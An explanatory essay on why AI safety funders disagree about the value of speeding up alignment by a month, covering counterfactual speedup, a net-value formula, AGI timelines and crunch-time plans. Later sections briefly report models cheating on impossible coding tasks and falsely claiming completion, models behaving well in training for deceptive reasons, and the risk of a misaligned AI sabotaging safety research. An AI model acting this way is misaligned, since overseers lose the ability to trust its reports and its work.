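# Why safety funders disagree about the value of speeding up AI alignment by a month

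## What does it mean to say that a grant sped up alignment by a month?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Practical work includes developing training methods, tests that catch a model deceiving its users, and tools for inspecting what happens inside a neural network. There is also theoretical work on how systems far beyond today's might behave. Many researchers do this work because they fear that a powerful AI with the wrong aims could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction.

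The most widely used alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and then they adjust the first model so that its answers score well. Developers don't have to define exactly what they want. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of helpfulness, which is hard to specify formally but which human raters can recognise well enough to train on. The paper also reports that all the leading AI companies use RLHF.

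Those companies do a good deal of alignment research themselves. Elsewhere, much of the money comes from philanthropists, mainly through grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Public bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also fund it. A grant can be as small as one person's living costs for six months. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a lightly fictionalised list of cases that this small-grants fund narrowly accepted or rejected, includes such a stipend for someone to continue independent safety research.

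Funders tend to describe the benefit of an alignment grant as time saved, because if the idea it funded is any good, somebody else would probably have had it later.

### Earlier than what?

Saying that a grant sped up alignment by a month compares what happened with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant. If a research group publishes a method in March, and somebody would have published it in September without the money, the grant produced a counterfactual speedup of six months. The September date is a judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant.

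Funders in global health have used this idea for years. *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025) describes how Open Philanthropy staff multiply the benefit per year by the number of years of benefit and the chance of success, then divide by the cost. For a new vaccine or drug, the years of benefit are the years of speedup, because a discovery, once made, tends to last. Staff assume five years by default, fewer in active fields, where someone else would probably have tackled the problem, and more in neglected fields.

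Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes how staff estimated the value of a trial testing atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an additional treatment for tuberculosis. They estimated that 5.5 million patients might benefit by the time the final trial reported, that 60% of them would take the drug, and that it would lower their death rate by 0.6 percentage points, preventing about 19,900 deaths per year. They valued a year of this benefit at $54 billion, where each dollar represents the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. They judged that the trial would bring adoption forward by one year, so they counted one year of benefit. With a 40% chance of success and total costs of $7 million, the estimated return was about 3,000 to 1. By the same arithmetic, if the drug works, a month of speedup is worth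 a twelfth of the $54 billion, or $4.5 billion.

The length of the speedup was uncertain even in this case. Staff later wrote that they should have estimated closer to three years than one, because few other funders were available and they had backed the lead researcher early. The estimate changed this much even though the drug already existed and was going through familiar kinds of trials. Open Philanthropy calls the exact figure in such cases highly debatable. It would be surprising if anyone could estimate the speedup from an alignment method more reliably, when companies with far more money than the grantee are working on related problems.

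The tuberculosis drug saves a roughly predictable number of lives in every month it is in use, so getting it a month earlier is worth about the same whether it would have come in 2032 or in 2033. An alignment method can bring some steady benefit of this kind, such as better-behaved chatbots, but safety funders mostly want it to be ready, tested and in use when somebody builds an AI that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that happens in 2035. Getting the method in early 2035 instead of early 2036 might prevent a catastrophe, but getting it in 2030 instead of 2031 would do little except give other researchers something to build on sooner, because it would be ready in time either way.

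So nobody can value an alignment speedup without some view about what the method has to arrive before. A timeline is a forecast of when AI powerful enough to transform society, or to cause a catastrophe, will arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them, and forecasts of its length range from weeks to years. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed for its podcast, has a short timeline. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median estimate is that takeoff, which he identifies with the full automation of AI research and development, happens by the end of 2028. If he is right, a grant made in the autumn of 2026 has a little over two years to make a difference before AI is doing the research. A funder who expects takeoff in 2050 could accept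 everything in the grantee's report and still have a very different view of what the six months were for.

### Three different things called a month

For a single grant, speeding up alignment by a month means that one method or result arrives a month earlier than it would have without the grant. All other methods, and dangerous AI, still arrive when they would have anyway.

People also use "a month" to mean a month's work by the whole field, which is a quantity of labour. Evaluators do sometimes count labour. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (Center for AI Safety, 2023), for instance, compares a prize competition and two conference events by the "Quality-Adjusted Research Years" each is expected to add. But the amount of labour a grant adds is a poor guide to how much sooner results arrive. If a field has 300 researchers (an invented round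 number) and a grant pays one extra person for six months, the grant adds six person-months, which the whole field works in less than half a working day. Yet the same grant may have brought one particular method forward by six months if nobody else was working on it, or not at all if three other groups were about to publish.

The month can also be a month's delay in the arrival of dangerous AI. If a regulation or a company's decision causes such a delay, every alignment researcher gets an extra month to work on every problem, and governments and security teams get an extra month to prepare. Advocates of buying time emphasize that the gain is multiplied across everyone in the field. Someone who delays dangerous AI by one day gives the imaginary field of 300 researchers an extra 300 researcher-days, more than most individuals could hope to contribute in a year of their own research. However,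 delaying an industry by a day is much harder than doing a day's research.

This confusion is easy to fall into and can greatly change how much a grant seems to be worth. Suppose the six-month stipend did bring one method forward by six months. A reader who takes "six months" to mean progress by the whole field will credit the grant with 300 times as much as a reader who converts the person-months into field time and gets a fiftieth of a month. The two readers may agree on all the facts and differ only in the units they use.

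### A formula for keeping the beliefs apart

Even if everyone agrees that speeding up alignment by a month means one method arriving a month earlier, there is still plenty to disagree about. A simple formula helps show where the disagreements lie. It is meant for sorting the arguments and isn't based on any funder's method.

**net value = s × k × v − c × d**

- *s* is the speedup in months: how much earlier the method arrives because of the grant.
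- *k* is the carry-over, between 0 and 1: the share of an earlier gain that still makes a difference after the crunch point, the moment when AI begins to do most AI research and progress may outrun human preparation.
- *v* is the fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, for each month of progress in hand.
- *c* is the number of months by which spillover brings dangerous AI closer. Spillover is the part of alignment work that also makes AI more capable or more profitable.
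- *d* is the rise in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, for each month lost in that way.

The answer is a reduction in the chance of catastrophe, measured in percentage points. To turn it into a value, a funder multiplies it by the value of what is at stake. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* treats the risk of an AI takeover this way, multiplying the change in the probability of avoiding takeover by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Funders may well disagree about the stakes, and someone who cares about all future generations will put them far higher than someone who counts only people now alive. But the stakes multiply the gain and the loss alike, so disagreeing about them can't turn a good grant into a harmful one.

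In this example, which uses invented numbers, a grant brings a method forward by six months, half of that gain carries over, and each month of progress in hand lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The work also makes AI slightly more useful, which brings dangerous AI closer by a quarter of a month, and each month lost raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points. The gain is 6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 points, the loss is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 points, and the net reduction in risk is 0.275 points. That would be an enormous effect for one grant, and real figures would presumably be much smaller, so the example is meant to show only the relative sizes of the gain and loss.

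The table changes one belief at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Belief behind the change | Gain | Loss | Net, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting case | 0.3 | 0.025 | +0.275 |
| *s* = 1, down from 6 | Companies would have developed or adopted the method almost as soon anyway, because it pays | 0.05 | 0.025 | +0.025 |
| *k* = 0.05, down from 0.5 | Once AI does most AI research, it will quickly redo nearly all of the earlier work | 0.03 | 0.025 | +0.005 |
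| *v* and *d* = 0.01, down from 0.1 | Powerful AI is a long way off, so any single month matters less | 0.03 | 0.0025 | +0.0275 |
| *c* = 4, up from 0.25 | The method makes AI much more capable or profitable, and dangerous AI comes months sooner | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The belief that companies would have developed the method anyway cuts the estimated value of the grant to an eleventh. (Researchers still argue over whether this was true of RLHF.) A belief in low carry-over cuts it to less than a fiftieth, and a belief in a long timeline cuts it to a tenth. Differences this large could easily lead one funder to make the grant and another to spend the money elsewhere. But a funder who holds any one of these beliefs, and otherwise accepts the starting numbers, would still agree that the grant did some good. A belief in a large spillover makes the estimated value negative, so two funders can agree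 that the method came six months early, and on how much that improved safety, but disagree about whether the grant did more good than harm.

The timeline changes the size of the grant's net effect but not its sign, because in the table it shrinks *v* and *d* together. If powerful AI is thirty years away, a month gained and a month lost are each one month in 360. Whenever *v* and *d* are equal, the sign depends only on whether *s* × *k* is greater than *c*. In the starting case, the lasting gain is three months and the spillover is one week, so the grant does good as long as it brings dangerous AI closer by less than three months.

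Two beliefs that would each only shrink the grant's value can make it negative when combined. A funder might think both that companies would have adopted the method only a month later (*s* = 1) and that little of the gain will survive the crunch point (*k* = 0.05). The gain then falls to 0.005 points while the loss stays at 0.025, for a net of −0.02. This funder thinks the grant did harm, despite agreeing with everyone else that the spillover was only a week.

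The example also favors the grant by setting *v* equal to *d*, which assumes that getting one method a month earlier protects people as much as losing a month for the entire field endangers them. That could be right for a method on which most other safety work depends, but it looks far too generous for one method among many. If *v* is 0.01 and *d* stays at 0.1, the net drops to +0.005.

Even the sign of *d* is open to dispute. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several possible reasons for thinking that fast progress is better for safety. Faster work now might make progress smoother, or might force it to be slower later. Or safety research might be most productive just before the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study something close to it, so the best plan would be to get near that point quickly and then stop. Anyone who accepts such an argument would make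 *d* negative, and spillover would then count in the grant's favour. With *c* = 4 and *d* = −0.1, the net is +0.7. But these are possibilities rather than measured effects, so they are more a reason to be unsure of *d* than to flip its sign. Coefficient Giving leans the other way. In its analysis of the returns to research spending in general, it considers a scenario in which today's research brings forward a technology like advanced AI, and sees a stronger case there for reducing the technology's long-term risks than for hastening it. That fits a positive *d* but doesn't tell us its size.

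The formula has no separate term for the chance that the research fails, so *s* has to be an average over success and failure. For example, a 40% chance of a fifteen-month speedup counts as six months. The formula also treats every month as equally valuable. That is tolerable for a few months but wrong for many, since the first month of readiness before a dangerous system appears probably matters more than the twenty-fourth. A funder choosing between grants would still have to divide the result by each grant's cost.

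### Has anyone put a price on a month?

No funder appears to have published a price for a month of alignment speedup, or for a month in either of the other two senses. The closest figures from a funder are the ones above for drugs and public health.

A private estimate does exist for the value of delaying artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day*, an admittedly unpolished post on an effective altruism forum, starts from figures by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which imply that a donor can buy a day of someone's life for about 50 cents. If AGI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, delaying it by one day gives ten billion people (rounded up) a 10% chance of one more day each. That makes a billion expected days of life, worth about $500 million. A 30-day delay would be worth $15 billion.

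That figure shouldn't be applied to alignment grants, because it estimates the value of delaying dangerous AI, whereas an alignment grant makes one method arrive earlier. It also holds the chance of extinction at 10%, so all of the value comes from the extra day that people live before the catastrophe. None comes from making the catastrophe less likely, which is the only thing that *v* and *d* measure. The post includes a guess that delay would also lower the risk by giving alignment research more time, and acknowledges that this matters most to anyone who cares mainly about future generations, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

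A commenter under the post objects to the price, arguing that GiveWell's 50 cents reflects how cheaply some charities can currently save lives, not what a day of life is worth. People in rich countries routinely pay thousands of dollars for an extra day. If donors could buy many days of delay at $500 million each, there would not be enough charitable money to buy them all, and grants would have to meet a higher standard. The commenter adds that no one has a project ready that could use $500 million to produce a day of delay.

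## Is a month worth more if powerful AI is close?

In the table above, a funder who thinks powerful AI is a long way off values each month of progress at a tenth of the starting figure. That tenth comes from a simple argument about diminishing returns, which has some merit but depends on how alignment research accumulates. Different assumptions about how it accumulates can shrink the difference or even reverse it.

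### Two years of work or twenty

Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so an extra month of work usually adds less when more work has already been done. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason for modelling this with a logarithm. Nobody knows even roughly how hard alignment is. Suppose the work needed is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000. Then going from 10 to 100 raises the chance of success as much as going from 100 to 1,000, with a tenth of the work. Under this assumption, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, so one more unit of work after *x* units adds an amount roughly proportional to 1/*x*.

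A field that starts from nothing and makes steady progress will have made 24 months of progress if dangerous AI arrives after two years. A 25th month would add ln(25/24) = 0.041 to the logarithm of that progress. If dangerous AI arrives after twenty years, a 241st month would add ln(241/240) = 0.0042, about a tenth as much.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the field starts from nothing. If ten years of useful work are already done, the extra month adds ln(145/144) = 0.0069 on the two-year timeline and ln(361/360) = 0.0028 on the twenty-year one, so a month on the longer timeline is worth two fifths of one on the shorter. A funder who thinks most past alignment research still applies to today's models should therefore see a much smaller difference between the timelines than one who thinks researchers have to start again with each new kind of system.

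Cotton-Barratt gives two reasons for favouring work on AI that may come soon. The first is diminishing returns, since many people, including some now at school, will be able to work on a danger that arrives in 2045, but only those working today can do anything about one that arrives in 2028. The second is nearsightedness, meaning that researchers have a better idea of what will be useful against a system that resembles today's. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of the time would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050.

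An early grant shouldn't get credit for everything it discovers, because solving the easy problems early leaves later researchers with harder ones, so their work achieves less. The logarithm already allows for this, since it counts only what an extra month adds to the final total. On a twenty-year timeline, somebody else would probably have solved the easy problem in year three, so the grant adds only a little more work on the hard problems at the end. On a two-year timeline, few people come later, and the easy problem might have stayed unsolved.

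A funder who isn't sure when powerful AI will arrive has to weight these values by their probabilities. Suppose a funder gives a 20% chance to it arriving in two years and an 80% chance to twenty, and assumes the field starts from nothing. The extra month is then worth 0.2 × 0.041 + 0.8 × 0.0042, or about 0.0115. Roughly 70% of that comes from the two-year scenario, even though the funder thinks it is unlikely.

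### When early work attracts more work

Cotton-Barratt built a version of this comparison with actual estimates in it. He called AI "soon" if it came within 20 years and "later" if it came 20 to 70 years out, and compared the value of a little extra work aimed at each:

**soon ÷ later = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (ratio of total work)**

One estimate of how much more valuable extra work is if powerful AI comes soon rather than later multiplies three ratios. The first is the probability of the soon scenario divided by that of the later one. The second is how relevant today's work would be to the soon problem compared with the later one, which allows for nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing what a more distant problem will need. The third is the total work the later problem will eventually receive, divided by the total for the soon one. People at Oxford's Future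 of Humanity Institute guessed at each ratio, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so extra work on the soon scenario came out about three times as valuable, even though they thought that scenario much less likely.

Estimates of the last term alone ranged from 1.4 to 30. Combining the lowest guess for every term gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153, though probably nobody held either set of views. Cotton-Barratt noted that using one person's estimates instead of another's could change the conclusion.

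He also tried an opposite assumption, that safety work attracts more safety work. If a grant makes the total amount of work ever done 1% larger, and the field then grows exponentially from that larger base, the total will always be 1% larger than it would have been. That adds ln(1.01), about 0.01, to the logarithm of the total whether the deadline is in two years or fifty, so the grant's value depends on how likely each scenario is and how little work people have done on it so far. His colleagues' median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much past work as the soon one. The value of work on the soon problem relative to the later one came out at 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 50% more valuable.

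The same reasoning applies to a month gained. If a field grows by 2% a month and a grant puts the whole field permanently a month ahead, the grant adds ln(1.02), or about 0.02, whether you measure after two years or twenty, so the tenfold difference disappears. This assumption is very favourable to the grant. Cotton-Barratt thought it probably unrealistic, since fields eventually stop growing exponentially and much of their growth has nothing to do with any particular grant. Still, some early papers do open up a topic and bring people into it, and a funder with a long timeline has good reason to pay for those. The same funder has very little reason to pay for a result that other groups would have found within the year, because any lead it gives the field soon disappears.

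### Why 2035 might matter more than 2027

Forethought extends the case for longer timelines by comparing three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. With more time, money earns returns, researchers train other researchers, and people come to understand the problem better. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, from which much safety funding comes, at 10–25% a year. At 15%, resources would quadruple in ten years. But governments and other philanthropists would have longer to notice the danger and spend on it, which would leave less for any one funder to do.

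It also adds a consideration that the logarithm leaves out: how good the future would be without a takeover may depend on the timeline. Two of the note's authors roughly estimate that the future is worth 30–50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, and 55–90% more than on the 2045 one. Their estimate for 2027 is lower mainly because of the risk that a handful of people seize control during a very rapid transition, and their estimate for 2045 is lower mainly because authoritarian governments, above all China's, would have more influence.

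These percentages shouldn't carry much weight. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable future, one author put the value of the 2035 future at 0.27 and the other put it at 0.068, so they differ by a factor of four on the value itself and agree only roughly on the ratio between timelines. They also admit that the same exercise on a different day could easily have ranked the short timeline higher. Even if the figures are right, the effect is small compared with diminishing returns. If a month of progress reduces risk ten times as much on a short timeline, a future worth 50% more on the medium timeline only reduces that advantage to about sevenfold.

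Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent AI takeover probably have the most leverage if full automation comes in 2 to 10 years, with researchers best placed to help at the short end of that range and funders at the long end. An experienced researcher can start work immediately. Setting aside which date is more likely, a researcher who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point if automation comes in 2035 should focus on the 2027 timeline only if they could lower the risk by more than about 1.5 points there. Forethought finds it plausible that many could. When time is short, however, there are too few trained people and working organisations for a funder to spend billions of dollars on. Over ten years, the funder can build those up and may eventually be able to pay for AI labour too.

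Forethought's distinction between funders and researchers is about how many months of progress each can produce by a given date. A month of progress made by that date does as much good whoever paid for it, so both should value it equally. In the formula, the distinction affects how much *s* a funder can buy but doesn't change *v*. It also applies mainly to large sums. A six-month stipend for someone who already knows the field is much closer to the researcher's case than to the problem of spending ten billion dollars before the end of 2027.

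The answer also depends on the kind of work. Forethought thinks outreach to school and university students is worth much less if full automation comes in 2027, whereas detailed plans that use existing techniques are worth most then.

### How fast should a funder spend?

If a month gained now is worth more when powerful AI is close, a funder who expects it soon should spend faster and save less. Two mathematical models support this conclusion, but they give very different spending rates.

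In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens imagines a funder with a fixed pot of money. Once a decade, the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date. If enough research has been done by then, the funder can spend the remaining money on other good things. Otherwise, everyone dies. If the median date for AGI is 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is one decade away, spending is 5% a year for the first decade, then falls to 1–2% if AGI hasn't arrived. If the median is a hundred years away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year.

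Cook and Corlouer reached much higher rates. In their model a single funder buys research and also influence over the companies that build AI, and tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. Their approximate averages for the years 2022 to 2030 depend on how hard they assume it is to make AGI go well:

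| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Different timelines can't explain the gap between the two models. With a median timeline of eight to ten years, Dickens's model gives 5% and Cook and Corlouer's gives 25–35%.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the models value leftover money. Dickens's funder values savings that survive the arrival of AGI, so spending a dollar on research means giving up the good it could do afterwards. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about success and places no value on money left after that. In an earlier version of Dickens's model, leftover money also had no value, and the funder spent a much larger share of its money each decade, under some conditions all of it. Dickens dropped that version because he thought it trivialised the question, since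 a funder that can buy only safety research should obviously buy a lot of it.

Cook and Corlouer also assume that the funder's capital grows by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%, so the funder can spend a large fraction every year without depleting it. When they assumed slower growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above the actual rate. They apply a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless, and a higher discount favors earlier spending. Dickens's model includes only one possible catastrophe. Unlike his, their model also includes influence, which fades with a half-life of about 2.8 years and gets more expensive as competitors arrive.

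The hard column of the table shows that later work can be worth more than early work, which a logarithmic curve rules out. Cook and Corlouer use an S-shaped curve, in which the chance of success barely moves at first, climbs steeply in the middle and then levels off. In an example with invented numbers, the chance of success reaches 50% after 120 months of progress, and most of the climb happens within about five years on either side. An extra month then adds 0.04 percentage points after two years of work, 1.25 points after ten years, and 0.01 points after twenty. The month is worth about thirty times as much if AI arrives in ten years as it is if AI arrives in two, because two years of work is very unlikely to be enough even with the extra month. This is why it can make sense to save when the problem is hard and AGI is some way off.

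How much a funder values a month should depend on how sure they are about the difficulty of alignment. A funder who is confident that it needs about ten years of work should use something like the S-curve, and may value a month very little on a two-year timeline. If they have no idea whether it needs one year or a hundred, they are averaging over many S-curves with their steep parts in different places, which gives something close to the logarithm.

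Neither model's exact percentages deserve much trust. Dickens calls his model a toy. Cook and Corlouer's has around 40 adjustable inputs, and they warn that some of their best guesses got no more than five minutes' thought. A reviewer thought their general approach was sound but wrote that the model contained mistakes large enough to make its quantitative conclusions unreliable. For instance, the relative value of spending before and after a final warning that AGI is near seemed to depend on the units in which the user entered the money. One of the two modellers replied that this error didn't affect the main results, which assume no spending after such a warning, but had not yet worked through the other mistakes. The reviewer also pointed out that a model with a single funder breaks down if several funders respond to one another's decisions, which is closer to how philanthropy works.

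Two rather different models support funders spending faster when AGI is near, but neither can show whether the right figure is 5% or 30%.

### How close is powerful AI?

Forecasts now differ by more than twenty years, and some of them have moved a long way within 2026.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, is at the short end. Its members track milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but the group was still quite uncertain. Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January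 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The AI Futures Project said that month that all of these August figures assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing them down.

Then in November the group's forecasts jumped. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of reaching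 it in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. He warned equally against plans that fail if the crucial events don't happen in 2027 and plans that need them to happen later.

Company leaders have also shortened their forecasts. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025, he said it could be five to ten years away.

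The long end of the range of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May the Institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median expert's forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median year of 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

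Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus fall between the two. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Their definition of AGI includes robotic abilities, which most worries about alignment don't depend on, and leaves out the ability to pursue long projects or have new scientific insights.

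| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces a company's human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | AGI, including robotics | 2033 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 |

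Part of the spread comes from differences in definition. An AI could take over AI research years before it could outperform good lawyers, accountants and managers, and even longer before a panel agreed that it had. The date when AI takes over AI research is probably more relevant to an alignment grant, so a funder who treats the table's 2050 date as the deadline is likely to underestimate the urgency.

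There is also evidence that the later forecasts are too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's own survey, for example, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours. But 18 months of underestimates don't show whether the remaining obstacles will take two years or fifteen to overcome.

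Even the slower forecasts make AI "soon" much more likely than Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought in 2015. Interpolating between the experts' figures puts about 40% of the probability of AGI before 2100 within the next twenty years. The ratio of soon to later is then about 0.7, compared with his colleagues' 0.22. If his colleagues' other median estimates still held, which is doubtful after eleven years, extra work on the soon scenario would be worth ten times as much as work on the later one in the direct model. It would be worth twice as much in the growth model, where work on the later scenario was previously worth more.

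The logarithm gives a sense of how far apart two funders at the extremes could be. One expects powerful AI at the end of 2027, about 14 months after November 2026, and the other expects it in the middle of 2050, about 280 months after. If the field is starting from nothing, an extra month is worth 19 times as much to the first funder as to the second. If the field already has ten years of useful work behind it, the month is worth 3 times as much. Both figures assume that the method is ready before powerful AI arrives, and a method due in 2029 would be too late for the first funder.

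## Does progress count only if it comes before AI automates AI research?

The comparison between 2027 and 2050 deadlines assumed that people do alignment research at a steady pace until powerful AI arrives. That probably won't hold near the end. After the crunch point, when AI does most AI research, it could also do alignment research, and people draw opposite conclusions about the value of earlier progress.

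One conclusion is that only early progress counts. Once AI is rapidly improving AI, people won't have time to test a new method, argue about the results and persuade a company to use it, so they will have to use whatever is ready. The other is that early progress hardly counts, because AI will do more alignment research in a few months than people did in all the years before. If an AI team can reproduce six months of human work in an afternoon, it makes little difference whether the humans finished in March or September.

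In the formula, the first conclusion puts the carry-over, *k*, close to 1, and the second puts it close to 0.

### Takeoff in weeks or in years

The answer depends largely on how long takeoff lasts, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, offers support for both sides. People don't think, learn or negotiate faster just because technology advances faster. If the last century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Some preparations, such as agreements to share power after AGI or reforms of slow institutions, are therefore feasible only if people work on them before takeoff.

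The same paper also estimates that the number of AI workers at a given level of ability could grow 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running them falls about tenfold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI research effort equals the human total at the crunch point and then grows 25-fold a year, it averages about 7.5 times human effort over the first year and about 190 times over the second. A takeoff that lasts two years instead of one therefore provides about 26 times as much AI labour.

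If takeoff lasts only a few weeks, AI has time to add perhaps a month or so of human-equivalent work, so nearly all alignment progress comes before AI automates AI research. If takeoff lasts a year or more, AI could do most of the alignment research done before superintelligence, provided that people can use its work and companies let it work on alignment.

A month of progress can have little value even if most of it carries over. If takeoff lasts a week and alignment needs another ten years of work, an extra month carries over in full but achieves almost nothing, as on the flat early part of the S-curve.

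Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when people have systems much closer to being dangerous. Researchers could then study real cases of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, or of models behaving well in training for deceptive reasons. This expectation is a reason to discount early work even if AI never does any alignment research. Christiano offers it as a background assumption and doesn't argue for it at length. It holds only if takeoff is slow enough for people to work with such systems before it is too late.

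Part of that period may already have begun. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A funder who accepts Christiano's view could reasonably think that a month of alignment research in 2026 is worth more than one in 2016, but less than one just before the crunch point.

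### Cotra's plan for crunch time

Ajeya Cotra described crunch time in detail in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She was then a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, where she had led grantmaking for technical AI safety, and has since moved to METR. She hopes that once AI can automate AI research, people will redirect much of its labour from building more powerful AI to protective work, such as alignment, defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and tools for making better collective decisions. Each generation of AI would help people align and control the next. She says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this in their public safety plans.

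The plan needs a period in which AI is very useful for safety research but not yet uncontrollable. Cotra thinks that even if nobody slows AI down, this period has to last at least six months to a year, and that people have to notice when it is approaching. If AI crosses some threshold and becomes superintelligent within days or weeks, the plan fails, probably before anyone realises what is happening. She considers twelve months a plausible default but doesn't think it is enough, and would like to stretch the transition to ten or twenty years.

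Even a long enough window won't help if AI becomes superb at AI research while it is still poor at everything else, including safety research. Such an AI could then find a design that quickly leads to general superintelligence. Cotra is somewhat reassured that a lot of safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning work, and says her friends who do such research already get big speedups from AI. She expects AI to help much less with moral philosophy, negotiation or policy.

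But Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies won't put enough AI labour into safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very smart human workers might assign only 100 of them to safety. That could be more than it had working on safety before, but still far too few for the speed of events. Competitors will be pressing the company to use its AI for further progress, and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, writes in a summary of the conversation that no company has committed to a particular share. She also takes seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI would deliberately do bad safety research, but she is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work out of early systems they don't trust if they monitor them and restrict what they can do.

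Cotra's advice for the time before the crunch is to do whatever AI will be comparatively bad at when it comes, especially things that inherently take a long time:

- building physical infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines;
- making political ideas familiar, such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, which can take years;
- helping governments adopt AI, so that regulators don't fall far behind the companies they regulate;
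- raising the share of AI labour that companies spend on safety step by step, since a large corporation will find it hard to redirect everything at once.

(She also wants foundations to be ready to spend heavily on AI labour.)

Cotra rejects this as a reason to save money now and let AI do the work later, saying that people "absolutely shouldn't be waiting until crunch time to do anything at all". She focuses on crunch time because many tasks should become easier to automate then, but she wants people to start using AI now for any useful task it can already do.

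### An early month as a share of all the work

An invented example shows how much the carry-over depends on AI labour. Suppose people do 36 months of alignment research before the crunch point, then people and AI together work at ten times human speed for the 12 crunch months. The total is 36 + 12 × 10 = 156 months of work at the earlier human pace. An extra early month adds about 1/156 to the logarithm of that total. If the AI labour is unusable and events move too fast for people to contribute, only the 36 months count, and the extra month adds about 1/36.

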